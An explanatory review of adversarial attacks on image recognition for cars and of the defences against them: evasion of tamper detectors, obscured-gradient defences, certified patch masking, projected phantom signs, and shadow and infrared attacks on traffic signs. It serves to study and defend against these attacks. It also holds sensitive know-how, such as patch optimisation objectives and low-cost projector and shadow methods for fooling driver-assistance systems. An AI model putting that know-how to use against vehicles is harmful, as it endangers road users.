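One group of developers added a class for tampered images to a digit classifier and trained it on examples. It caught 98.5% of the digits altered by an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner targeted the classifier and its new class together, their attack succeeded every time, and the average change to the image had to be only about 10% larger. Hiding the trained detector from the attacker did not help much. Carlini and Wagner trained a copy on different data, and the images they made to fool the copy also fooled the original 98% of the time.

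Another detector exploited a statistical difference between clean and altered digits that was specific to the MNIST image collection. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a frame whose border pixels are almost always zero, and standard attacks had changed those pixels slightly. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border alone, and the difference disappeared on the colour photographs. A detector for road signs could fail for a similar reason if, for example, all its altered training signs came from the same printer.

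The detector that held up best switched off a random selection of the network's neurons, ran the image through, repeated this many times and raised an alarm if the network's answers varied too much. The first adaptive attack failed. The detector still caught 60% of the altered images, and a developer who stopped testing there would have reported a working defence. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to a poorly behaved penalty term in the attack, replaced it with an average over many random versions of the network, and then succeeded 98% of the time. On the colour photographs, the change had to be about five times as large as without the detector, but people still could not see it.

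Carlini and Wagner also criticised how developers reported their results. On the colour photographs, the extra-class approach could catch 70% of altered images only by flagging 40% of the clean ones. They recommended that developers state how many altered images a detector catches at a false alarm rate of 1%. Even a 1% rate would be far too high on the road. If one sign in 10,000 were altered, there would be about 100 false alarms for each altered sign.

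If one detector fails, several together might still succeed, since an image would have to get past all of them. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested this with one set of detectors designed to work together and another assembled from separate proposals. Adaptive attacks beat both sets with small changes to the images, and neither set was much stronger than its individual parts. In the toll example, this means there was a third kind of masking that got past every detector, so choosing among these detectors at random would not have helped much.

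### 2018: defences that hid the gradient

Other developers tried to make the classifier itself harder to attack. Most attacks use a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's score. In the toy classifier, the gradient is the list of weights. If a defence makes the gradient useless, these attacks fail and the classifier looks robust.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. All nine were claimed to resist attackers with full knowledge, though without a mathematical proof. Seven depended on obscured gradients. Some included a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others added randomness, which changed the gradient on every run, or passed the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank to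 nothing or exploded.

The team defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Where a step had no usable gradient, they used the gradient of a smooth function that behaved similarly. Where a defence was random, they averaged over many runs using expectation over transformation, the method Athalye had used to make printed images work from many angles. One defence enlarged each image by a random amount and added a random border. Its developers' strongest attack had left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and they considered averaging over more of the random variations "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues did this and reduced the accuracy to zero.

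Some of these failures showed signs in the developers' own results. An attacker who knows everything about a network should do at least as well as one who knows nothing. If a black-box attack or a blind random search works better than a white-box attack, something is wrong with the white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues also rejected the idea that a defence is stronger because attacks on it take longer to compute. An attack that takes ten seconds instead of one still works, so slowing attacks down does little to stop escalation.

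The two defences that did not rely on obscured gradients both used adversarial training, in which the network practises on attacks as it learns. If θ stands for the network's weights and δ for a change of at most ε to each pixel, training looks for the θ that minimises

the average over all training images x of [ the largest error that any allowed δ can cause on x + δ ].

*Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) models the conflict as a game in which the classifier is the leader and the attacker is the follower, so the classifier must account for the attacker's best reply from the start. The better of the two adversarially trained networks correctly classified 47% of the colour photographs when an attack could change each pixel by up to about 8 of 255 brightness steps. The result held up on re-testing, but it is modest because the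 network still misclassified more than half of the photographs under attack. The network was also trained only against small changes of one particular kind.

Combining adversarial training with another defence could make a network less accurate under attack. One team recoded each pixel's brightness as a row of on/off values, added adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. In the re-test, accuracy fell to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieved by itself, because the network had been trained against a weaker attack.

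### 2020: thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

In response to the criticism, more developers began testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Hardly any had done so in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined whether the defences had become stronger as a result. The researchers chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and weakened all of them, usually with a simpler attack than the developers had used. The developers of twelve confirmed the results. The researchers picked defences that illustrated different ideas rather than sampling at random, but they did so before they knew which would fail.

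One of the detectors added noise to an image and checked how the classifier responded. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the image near the border between two labels, where a little noise can change the label back. If the attack continues past that point, the classifier labels the image with abnormally high confidence. The detector looked for either sign and, according to its developers, caught 71% of altered images. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until the classifier gave it nearly the same scores as an ordinary image from another class, which made the classifier's confidence normal. The detector then caught only 17% of the altered images, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

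The strongest detector had a separate, adversarially trained checker for each class. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to survive. Then they noticed that the developers' attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong checkers at once, although an attacker needs to fool only the checker for the label the classifier gives. When they aimed the attack at one checker at a time, robust accuracy at a 5% false alarm rate fell from 30% to 11% in one version of the system and from 55% to 37% in the other. They doubted that it would fall much further, so the defence kept some of its value.

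Most of the developers had tried in good faith to attack their own defences, but many had reused an attack built for another defence or given their own attack a goal that did not quite match what an attacker needs. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that attacks have to be designed by hand for each defence. AutoAttack, the best automated tool of the time, only partly defeated two defences that the researchers broke completely, and it could not be applied directly to detectors. They also observed that for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it, so stopping a list of known attacks is little evidence that a defence will stop the next one.

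### Why detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

Developers had turned to detecting altered images because it seemed easier than classifying them correctly. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that the two tasks are closely related in difficulty when the changes are small.

A detector in this proof is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust at distance ε on a clean image x if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every image within distance ε of x. It may not reject x itself, because then a detector that rejected everything would count as robust. An ordinary classifier cannot reject, so to be robust it must label all of these images correctly. By the theorem, anyone who has a detector robust at distance ε can use it to build a classifier robust at distance ε/2.

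The new classifier receives an image x̂, which may have been altered. If the detector gives x̂ a label, the classifier uses that label. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches the images within ε/2 of x̂ until it finds one, x′, that the detector accepts, and uses the detector's label for x′.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved a clean image x by at most ε/2 to get x̂.

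1. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x and a robust detector never gives a wrong label there.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the search is bound to find something. The clean image x is itself within ε/2 of x̂, and the detector accepts it.
3. The search may come across a different image x′ first. But a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The detector's label for x′ must therefore be correct too.

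The same reasoning applies to codes that correct errors in messages. If a sender transmits "yes" as 111 and "no" as 000, the receiver can detect up to two wrong digits, because two errors never turn one codeword into the other. The receiver can correct only one wrong digit, by choosing the nearer codeword.

This classifier could not run in a car because it would have to search too many images. If each of the toy image's 10,000 pixels can take five values, from two steps darker to two steps brighter, there are 5¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ images to check, a number with almost 7,000 digits. Tramèr argues that the classifier is still informative because it needs no more training data than the detector did. Researchers know of no way to make classifiers more robust just by spending more computing time on each image, and the evidence suggests that a lack of data is what limits them. So if a detector implies a classifier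 far better than any known one, it either is a major breakthrough or, more probably, was tested too weakly.

Tramèr applied this check to fourteen published detectors, and the results reported for twelve of them implied a classifier much better than the best one known at the time. One team reported 75% robust accuracy on the colour photographs at a distance of 2.9. If that were true, a slow classifier with 75% accuracy would exist at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Most of the fourteen teams had not tested their detectors against adaptive attacks.

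The theorem also works in reverse, so a classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector that is robust at ε. Certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, fit the pattern well. The best certified classifier Tramèr looked at reached 39% accuracy at one distance, and a certified detector reached 37% at twice that distance. Detection's advantage is therefore a factor of two in the size of the change it can withstand.

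### What carries over to road signs

The theorem does not cover a sticker on a stop sign. The third step of its proof needs a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Tramèr notes that the usual measure for patches, the size of one connected block of pixels, does not satisfy it. If someone puts one sticker at the top of a sign and another at the bottom, each is a small block, but together they do not form one. A detector that withstands any single sticker may therefore fail on a sign with two, so the proof fails for patches.

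Counting stickers of a fixed size does give a proper distance, so the theorem applies again. A detector that withstood any two stickers would yield a slow classifier that withstood any one. A developer who claims to have such a detector should therefore expect as much scrutiny as one who claims to have such a classifier. But a detector for single stickers could in principle be much easier to build than a classifier that gives the right answer despite them.

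A roadside attacker can make visible changes to a sign as long as passing drivers ignore them, which allows far more freedom than the laboratory attacks on detectors had. But a bigger change also leaves more for a detector to find. An adaptive attacker also has to evade the detector in every combination of distance, angle and light in which the sign is meant to fool the car. In the laboratory, evading a detector required only about 10% more distortion, but those attacks fed image files straight to the network, so the result may not hold for printed stickers.

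In most of these re-tests the attacker knew everything about the defence, which is more than a stranger could normally find out about a car. But someone who owns the same model can privately test altered signs on it as often as they like. So the lesson applies to cars with few reservations, and even a high detection rate on old attacks is very weak evidence of how well a detector will work against an attacker who knows it is there.

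A car also needs a safe way to respond to an alarm. Under Tramèr's definition, rejecting an altered image counts as a success. But when a car approaches a junction, rejecting a stop sign is a success only if the driver, the map or some other safeguard takes over. If the software discards suspicious signs, an attacker can make the car miss a stop sign by deliberately triggering the detector instead of fooling it.

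## 2018 to 2024: defences that find or cover stickers

The tamper detectors that failed in 2017 and 2020 mostly faced attackers who could change every pixel of an image slightly. An attacker with a sticker can change the pixels under it as much as they like but can't change the rest of the image. The defender therefore knows that most of the image is genuine, and can try to find the altered part or cover it.

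### Large changes in a small area

If x is the clean image and p the patch, the altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p,

where m is 1 for pixels under the patch and 0 everywhere else. Nothing in this formula limits the change to a single pixel. The toy sign classifier misread a 30 as an 80 after large changes to only 5% of its pixels.

Real networks can be just as sensitive. In *Local Gradients Smoothing*, Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018) attacked Inception v3, a standard photograph classifier, with square patches near the edge of the image, where they were least likely to cover the main object. A patch covering about 2% of the image cut the classifier's accuracy from 75.6% to 11%, and one covering about 4% cut it to 0.8%. These patches existed only in image files, and each lost its effect if it moved even slightly. A printable patch that works in many scenes has to be larger, covering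 about 10% of the image for a success rate of around 90%.

To find a printable patch, attackers use expectation over transformation to cover many views, and they also average over many pictures. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, give the usual objective. For a hiding attack, the attacker looks for the patch p that minimises

E<sub>x∼X, t∼T</sub> [ C(A(x, p, t)) ] + λ × TV(p).

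A(x, p, t) is picture x with patch p pasted in and transformed by t, which, for example, rotates or enlarges the patch. C is the detector's confidence that the object is there, and E is the average over the pictures X and transformations T. Because of this average, a single patch can work in pictures the attacker never used.

TV stands for total variation, the sum of the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of four pixels with brightness 0, 255, 0, 255 has a total variation of 765, while 0, 85, 170, 255 has 255. The weight λ sets how strongly the search favours smooth patches. Smoothness helps in practice because printing and distance destroy fine detail first, and it also matters for defences that look for rough texture.

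### Sharp edges and disorder

Patches often look like dense, colourful noise, so several defences search for image regions with unusual statistics. The method of Naseer and colleagues, LGS (local gradients smoothing), looks for sharp changes in brightness. "Gradient" here means the difference between neighbouring pixels, not the effect of a pixel on the classifier's score. LGS works in three steps:

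1. It measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel and rescales the result to a number g between 0 and 1.
2. It divides the image into small overlapping blocks and selects those where the average g is above a threshold.
3. It multiplies each pixel in the selected blocks by 1 − s × g, where s is the strength of the smoothing, and never lets the result fall below zero.

At a strength of 2.3, a pixel with g = 0.2 keeps 54% of its brightness, and any pixel with g above about 0.43 turns black. This blacks out the busiest parts of the patch and leaves smooth areas of the picture unchanged.

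With LGS at this strength, Inception v3 correctly classified 70.9% of photographs with a 2% patch and 69.4% of those with a 4% patch. Accuracy on clean photographs fell from 75.6% to 71.1%. An earlier defence, digital watermarking, processed the region that most influenced the classifier's answer. In a clean photograph, this region is usually the object itself, so the classifier did worse on clean photographs (52.8%) than on those with a 2% patch (67.7%).

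Naseer and colleagues also tried an attack that approximated the defence's gradient, and LGS resisted it better than the other methods they tested. But Chiang and colleagues later showed that LGS was ineffective against an attacker who knew both the defence and the model, according to *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021). LGS relies on the assumption that a patch needs sharp changes in brightness to work. Zheng and colleagues found that giving smoothness more weight in the patch objective made LGS easy to bypass.

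Jedi, published in 2023, looks for regions with high entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values are. Entropy is zero if every pixel in a region has the same brightness, and 8 bits if all 256 brightness levels are equally common. Jedi assumes that a low-entropy patch can't fool the model, so an attacker would naturally try to make one. In this case the assumption held up better, because lowering a patch's entropy also weakened the attack. That is encouraging, but the 2017 re-tests showed that one failed adaptive attack proves little. A detector of this kind could also mistake leaves or gravel for a patch, because they can have high entropy too.

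### A second network that looks for patches

Developers can train a second network to find patches from example pictures instead of choosing a statistic by hand. SAC (2022) marks the suspected patch pixel by pixel and removes it before the main detector processes the image. NAPGuard (2024) treats the patch as one more kind of object to detect, and its training emphasizes patches that look like ordinary pictures.

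SAC depends on new patches resembling those in its training set. It also adds a second network for the attacker to fool, but this takes only one more penalty term in the attack's formula, as with the tamper detectors of 2017. Zheng and colleagues found SAC easy to bypass in adaptive tests.

PAD (2024) uses SAM, a large general-purpose model that divides any image into its separate objects, and looks for a region whose content doesn't match its surroundings. PAD stayed largely effective under the same adaptive tests. The researchers attribute this to SAM's complexity, which makes it hard to compute a useful gradient for the attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had found in 2018 that better attacks often overcome this kind of difficulty, so the result may not last. PAD also took about 30 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres.

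### Models of what ordinary pictures look like

A generative model learns from a large collection of images and can produce new ones like them. DIFFender and NutNet, both from 2024, use such models to find the parts of an image that differ from ordinary pictures. In principle this can expose new kinds of patch, because the defence relies more on what normal images look like than on a list of attacks.

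This approach assumes that a working patch has to look abnormal. But attackers can use generative models too, and have produced patches that resemble dogs or cartoons. A model that flags whatever is out of place on a stop sign would also flag a harmless band sticker.

NutNet was easier to defeat with an adaptive attack than DIFFender. DIFFender uses a diffusion model, which builds images from random noise, so the gradient changes on every run. In 2018, averaging the gradient over many runs was enough to defeat other random defences, but each run of a diffusion model takes a lot of computation.

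In the 2025 comparison by Zheng and colleagues, PAD, NAPGuard and NutNet did best against attacks that were not designed to evade them. None of these methods has a proof of robustness, so each could still fail against an attack its developers did not anticipate.

### Covering every possible position

A certified defence removes that uncertainty within stated limits. Xiang and colleagues designed one, PatchCleanser, for image classifiers. They assumed that the attacker knows everything about the defence and can put any pixels into one small region anywhere in the image. PatchCleanser doesn't try to recognise the patch, and the defender needs only an upper estimate of its size.

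If the software covers every part of the image in turn, at least one view will hide the whole patch. Knowing which view to trust is hard, because the attacker may control the classifier's output in all the others.

Take a picture of a stop sign divided into 13 vertical columns, and a sticker up to two columns wide. Three masks, each five columns wide, are enough:

- Mask A covers columns 1 to 5.
- Mask B covers columns 5 to 9.
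- Mask C covers columns 9 to 13.

A two-column sticker can start at any column from 1 to 12. Mask A hides all of it if it starts at columns 1 to 4, mask B if it starts at columns 5 to 8, and mask C if it starts at columns 9 to 12. Neighbouring masks share a column so that at least one mask always covers the whole sticker.

Suppose an attacker covers columns 6 and 7 with a sticker that makes the classifier output "80 limit". In the first round, PatchCleanser applies one mask at a time.

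| Mask | Columns still visible | Sticker visible | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6–13 | yes | 80 limit |
| B | 1–4 and 10–13 | no | stop |
| C | 1–8 | yes | 80 limit |

A majority vote would give the wrong answer, so PatchCleanser runs a second round to check the label that lost the vote. It leaves mask B in place and adds each of the three masks in turn. Since B already hides the sticker, the classifier outputs "stop" all three times, and PatchCleanser accepts that label.

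If the sticker works only under mask A, the labels are "80 limit", "stop" and "stop", so "80 limit" is now the minority label. PatchCleanser keeps mask A in place and adds each of the other masks in turn. Mask B hides the sticker, so the classifier outputs "stop" under masks A and B together, which conflicts with its output under mask A alone. PatchCleanser therefore rejects "80 limit" and returns the majority label, "stop".

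The full procedure can end in three ways:

1. **Agreement.** If all the one-mask views get the same label, PatchCleanser outputs it.
2. **A confirmed minority.** If they disagree, PatchCleanser takes each view whose label lost the vote and adds every mask in turn. If all the resulting views get the same label, it outputs that label.
3. **The majority.** If no minority view passes this check, it outputs the majority label.

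### Why two masks give a guarantee

The guarantee depends on a test on the clean picture. Researchers apply every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself, and check that the classifier labels each resulting view correctly. Masks A, B and C give six views, the hardest being A with C, which leaves only columns 6 to 8 visible. If the classifier labels all six correctly, no sticker up to two columns wide can make PatchCleanser output a wrong label. The proof covers the three endings one by one.

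1. **Agreement.** At least one mask hides the whole sticker. The view under that mask is the same as a view of the clean picture, so its label is correct. If all the views agree, they agree on the correct label.
2. **A confirmed minority.** Whichever mask PatchCleanser leaves in place, one of the masks it adds hides the sticker. That view shows the clean picture under two masks, and the classifier got all such views right. A wrong label will therefore always meet at least one contradiction and can't pass.
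3. **The majority.** Suppose the majority label were wrong. The view that hides the sticker has the correct label, so it would be in the minority, and PatchCleanser would check it. Every mask added to it gives another sticker-free view with the correct label. The view would pass, and PatchCleanser would already have output the correct label at the second ending. So if PatchCleanser gets as far as the third ending, the majority is right.

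The proof holds whatever is printed on the sticker. If each column were a single grey pixel with 256 brightness levels, a two-column sticker would have 12 × 256², or 786,432, combinations of position and pattern. Six checks on the clean picture account for all of them, so an adaptive attack has no advantage.

A car can apply the masks but can't run the test on a sign in front of it, because the test needs a clean picture and the correct label. Researchers run the test on collections of labelled images and report the share that pass, called certified accuracy. An image that fails may still resist an attack, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

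### How much the guarantee covers

Xiang and colleagues normally used 36 masks in a six-by-six grid. For a patch covering 2% of the image, each mask covers about 8%, so two masks leave more than 80% of the picture visible. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, their best version classified 83.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same network without the defence. Its certified accuracy was 62.1%, up from 26% for the best earlier method. With only ten easily distinguished classes, certified accuracy rose to 96.4%.

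An earlier masking defence, Minority Reports, raised an alarm instead of giving a label when its predictions for different masked views of an image disagreed, so an attacker could make it reject every image. PatchCleanser always gives a label. When the researchers tuned Minority Reports to similar accuracy on clean images, both defences had a certified accuracy of about 60%. In that comparison, always giving a label barely lowered certified accuracy.

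The six image collections in the study included flowers and house numbers but no set of road signs. A stop sign should suit the method well, because its shape and colour identify it even when part of it is covered. Speed-limit signs are harder because some, such as 30 and 80, differ only in the first digit. If the masks hide that digit, the classifier has only the zero to work with, and the test fails for at least one of the two signs, however good the classifier is.

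The guarantee weakens as the patch grows. If a 60 cm sign fills the picture, a 2% patch is a square less than 9 cm across. Certified accuracy on ImageNet fell to 46.1% for a patch covering about 8% of the image, and to 20.5% for one covering a quarter of it. If the real patch is larger than the defender's estimate, the proof no longer applies. Overestimating its size is safer and hardly affects accuracy on clean images, but fewer of those images can be certified.

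Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, it was 68.2% against one square patch covering 1% of the image and 49.8% against any rectangle of that area. It was 63.2% against one 2% patch but 45.8% against two 1% patches. To handle two patches, the defence needs a mask for every pair of positions, and the test has to cover every combination of four masks. The full-size poster that Eykholt and colleagues put over a stop sign is outside any such limit. So are some of the road-sign attacks listed in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025), which use light instead of a sticker and can affect the whole sign.

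Speed is another obstacle. With 36 masks, PatchCleanser needs 36 classifications when all the views agree, and up to 1,296 when they don't. It averaged 0.67 seconds per image on one graphics processor. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h that can make out a sign from 50 metres would process five images before passing it, while its camera would capture more than a hundred. A version with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds, but its certified accuracy was only 44.3%. Several processors can share the work, and a car could check only some frames.

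### Detectors and half-covered pictures

PatchCleanser labels a picture that already has the sign in it, but a car's software must also find the sign. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) adapted masking to detectors, particularly to counter hiding attacks. The method draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blanks out one side and runs the detector on the other, then swaps the sides, which produces 120 masked images in total. If a sticker is on the left of a sign, blanking out everything to the left of a vertical line just past the sticker removes the sticker and leaves part of the sign visible.

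The same object turns up in many views, so ObjectSeeker has to remove duplicates without letting the attacker exploit this step. It drops a box from a masked view only if a box with the same label, found in the full image, covers more than 60% of it. It then merges the remaining boxes that overlap heavily. An attacker therefore can't make the sign disappear by adding false boxes, because a false box can replace a genuine one only if it covers most of the same area and has the same label.

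Unlike PatchCleanser, ObjectSeeker doesn't need an estimate of the patch's size to run, although researchers still have to specify one when they calculate the guarantee. They tested it on KITTI, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car, with one square patch covering 1% of the image. Average precision on clean images, a combined measure of missed objects and false detections, was 92.9%, compared with 93.2% without the defence. The share of objects that no such patch could hide depended heavily on where the attacker could put it:

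| Position of the patch | Objects with a guarantee |
|---|---|
| Far from the object | 82.3% |
| Close to the object | 48.9% |
| On the object | 10.3% |

The last row is the relevant one for a sticker on a sign, and even there, detecting any part of the object counts as a success. The figure partly reflects how the researchers define the attack. They fix the patch's size relative to the whole image, so it can completely cover a small or distant object, which no defence can then find. A real sticker looks smaller with distance, as the sign does. A test that set the sticker's size relative to the sign would be fairer, but it would also need different data, because KITTI's categories in this experiment were vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

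The guarantee covers only hiding attacks. It ensures that the output contains a box with the correct label, but there may be false boxes too. A car could get both "stop" and "80 limit" for the same sign and would need some other way to choose between them.

Like PatchCleanser, ObjectSeeker is much weaker against two patches. On a collection of everyday photographs, it could guarantee detection of 18% of objects against one patch on the object, but only 5.1% against two patches of half the size. The two-patch figure comes from just 200 images and a sample of the possible patch positions. To make ObjectSeeker faster, Xiang and colleagues used fewer lines and smaller images and spread the work over eight graphics processors. That version handled 25 images a second, close to a normal camera's frame rate, but needed far more hardware than an undefended detector.

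### Training on patches

Adversarial training avoids the extra processing on the road because it changes only how the network learns. To defend against patches, developers remove the limit on how much each pixel can change but confine the changes to a small region, so the network trains on the most damaging patch that fits there.

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that only a few early studies trained models on images with adversarial patches, and those models were classifiers. Finding the most damaging position for a patch took many trial runs per image. Detectors multiply the number of runs because their images usually contain several objects, each of which needs its own patch. If the patch always sits in the same place on an object, the detector can also learn to use it to locate the object, which defeats the purpose of the training.

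PBCAT places a patch at random on each object, divides it into smaller squares and keeps the half where changes affect the detector's error most. Choosing the squares takes one pass through the network instead of many trials. Using larger patches alone made training collapse, possibly because they destroyed too much of the object for the network to learn anything. PBCAT therefore combines small patches with a faint change of at most 4 in 255 brightness steps across the whole image.

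The combination also helped against attacks that were not used in training. Faster R-CNN detected people wearing two kinds of clothing patterned to hide them with an average precision of 60.2% and 56.4%. These tests were adaptive, but they involved people rather than signs and provide no proof of robustness. The trained detector runs at its normal speed, whereas PatchCleanser and ObjectSeeker both slow the model down.

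## 2020 to 2026: attacks made with light, and the countermeasures

Most defences against stickers assume that the attacker has made a lasting change to a small part of the picture. Light can cover a whole sign, and it disappears when the attacker switches off the lamp, so an inspector who arrives later finds nothing wrong. The attacker can also wait for a particular car and target only that one. If the light is infrared, people see an ordinary sign even during the attack.

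Attacks made with light also have drawbacks. The attacker usually needs equipment with its own power supply near the road, where somebody may find it, and the light has to compete with the sun. *WIP: Adversarial Retroreflective Patches* (2024) describes a compromise, a patch that sends light back towards its source and works best at night. It needs no power, but it stays on the sign as evidence.

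### Signs that are only pictures

A projector can make a car detect a sign where there is none. *MobilBye* (2019) used a projector mounted on a drone to show traffic signs to the advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) of a moving car. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to images that appear for only a fraction of a second, which it called phantoms. A phantom is an appearing attack that needs no knowledge of the car's software, because the attacker shows the camera a normal picture of a sign or a person.

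The researchers projected an image of a pedestrian onto a closed road in front of a Tesla Model X travelling at 18 mph on cruise control, and the car braked to 14 mph. In another test, they inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a television screen, used in place of a digital billboard, and Tesla's autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. A Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance camera that owners can add to a car, gave false notifications in response to projected signs.

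Accounts differ on how long the stop sign was visible. The project page by Nassi and colleagues gives 125 milliseconds, but Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by "phantoms"* links that figure to the Mobileye, and the researchers later gave 500 milliseconds for the Tesla test. A driver is much more likely to notice an image that lasts 500 milliseconds than one that lasts 125.

The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could not have detected a flat image. Nassi and colleagues suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, in which the car reacts to an obstacle even if only the camera detects it. Such a policy makes sense when the alternative is ignoring a real pedestrian, but it also lets an attacker make the car brake with a picture. The researchers say the equipment costs a few hundred dollars and the attack leaves no evidence at the scene, though a car that stores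 its camera footage would still have a recording of the phantom.

### Telling a projection from a real sign

Patch detectors are little help against phantoms, because a phantom has no strange pattern to find. The team's own detector, GhostBusters, tries to judge whether the sign is a physical object. It uses four small neural networks, each with a different input:

- The context network receives the surroundings with the sign blanked out, and estimates whether a sign belongs there.
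- The surface network receives the sign in colour, and checks for bricks, leaves or other texture showing through.
- The light network receives only the brightness, since a projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one reflects.
- The depth network receives a map of how far each part of the picture has moved between frames.

A fifth network combines the results. The January 2020 version of *Phantom of the ADAS* used only context, surface and light.

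The depth cue works because nearby objects move across the image faster than distant ones. When the car moves forward by 1 metre, the distance in the image between an object Z metres ahead and the point the car is heading for grows by a factor of Z / (Z − 1). If a real sign 20 metres ahead starts 150 pixels to the right of that point, it moves to 150 × 20/19, or about 158 pixels. A wall 60 metres ahead, seen right beside the sign, moves only to 150 × 60/59, or about 152.5 pixels. A sign projected onto the wall moves with the wall, so it shows no motion relative to its background. The cue is weaker for a real sign that hangs flat on a wall, and the decision then has to come from the other networks.

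GhostBusters detected 99.4% of the phantoms in its test and flagged no real signs. One ordinary network trained for the same task detected 97.6%. GhostBusters took just over a thousandth of a second per sign, which is fast enough for a car.

The researchers chose the alarm threshold to produce zero false alarms, so that result is less impressive than it sounds. The test had about 5,100 images, some of real signs and some of phantoms. Even if all of them had shown real signs, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about one in 1,700. The images also came from the same collection as the training data, which the team recorded on night drives through a city and past phantoms projected onto nine surfaces.

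The researchers tested GhostBusters against attackers who knew how it worked, using eight standard white-box attacks. The four networks together held up much better than any one of them alone. An attacker with a projector has less freedom than these attacks allow, since nobody can project depth onto a flat wall. But the eight attacks were general-purpose, not designed for GhostBusters as Tramèr and colleagues recommend.

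Roadside equipment might one day use radio to confirm to passing cars that a sign is real. According to the first version of the paper, this would reduce the opportunities for phantom attacks but not eliminate them.

### Shadows

GhostBusters is much less suited to detecting attacks on genuine signs, because a real stop sign with light or shade cast on it is still in a plausible place and at the right depth.

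Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, found that a natural-looking shadow alone can cause a misreading. They measured shadows in photographs and found that a shaded surface keeps, on average, 43% of its lightness and nearly all of its colour. They then ran a black-box search for harmful shadow positions, using only the classifier's scores. At average darkness, the shadows fooled LISA-CNN in 98.2% of test images and GTSRB-CNN in 90.5%. With the faintest shadows tested, the rates were 72.7% and 66.7%.

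For an outdoor test, the team cast a shadow on an American 25 mph sign and filmed it with an approaching camera. The classifier misread the sign in all 220 frames and read it as 35 mph in 95.9% of them, so a majority vote across frames would also have produced the wrong speed limit. The test shared two weaknesses with the 2017 sticker study, because the researchers marked the sign by hand in every frame and used the same two classifier designs.

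The shadow attack needs one strong light source, because several lamps or an overcast sky leave too little contrast. The attacker also can't directly choose which wrong answer the system gives. Because the sun moves, a shadow soon stops working. In a simulation with eight German speed-limit signs, the misreading lasted between dozens of seconds and several minutes.

Real shadows often fall on signs, so a car can't treat every shaded sign as suspicious. The better option is to make the classifier less sensitive to shade. Zhong and colleagues retrained both networks on images with random shadows. The share of images on which the attack failed rose from 1.7% to 40.9% for LISA-CNN, but only from 9.5% to 25.6% for GTSRB-CNN.

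Wang, Mayor and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*, gave the network an outline drawing of each sign alongside the colour image. A shadow changes the brightness of a digit but leaves most of its outline intact. With shadows of average darkness, the network withstood the attack on 78% of the German signs, and its accuracy on clean images fell by about one percentage point. The attacker searched for shadows using the defended network's own scores, which made the test fairer than replaying old attacks. The researchers still called the result insufficient for sign recognition.

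Later work has mostly used altered images. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) applied the shadow attack to Street View photographs of real signs. In *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations* (2025), Khan, Choi and colleagues compared shadows, patches of light and simulated obstructions. Networks with a spatial transformer, a component that straightens and recentres the image before it is classified, were the most resistant, especially to changes in lighting. Nobody knows yet whether that advantage holds on the road.

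### From visible to invisible light

Before the shadow study, other groups had fooled classifiers in physical tests by shining laser beams or projecting computed patterns onto objects. Zhong and colleagues point out that people easily notice the light. A driver who sees a coloured pattern on a stop sign at night might take over or report it to the police.

Attackers can avoid this by using light that cameras can detect but people can't, either infrared or a flicker too fast for the eye to see. Many cameras record a picture row by row, so a rapidly flickering lamp brightens some rows and not others, leaving stripes in the picture. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an attack that uses such stripes on road signs.

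People see light with wavelengths up to about 760 nanometres, while the silicon sensors in digital cameras detect wavelengths up to about 1,000. Most everyday cameras have a filter that blocks infrared light, which would otherwise add a red, purple or magenta tint to the picture. Many car cameras lack this filter because the extra light helps them at night. A pattern of infrared light on a sign can therefore be bright in the car's picture but invisible to people.

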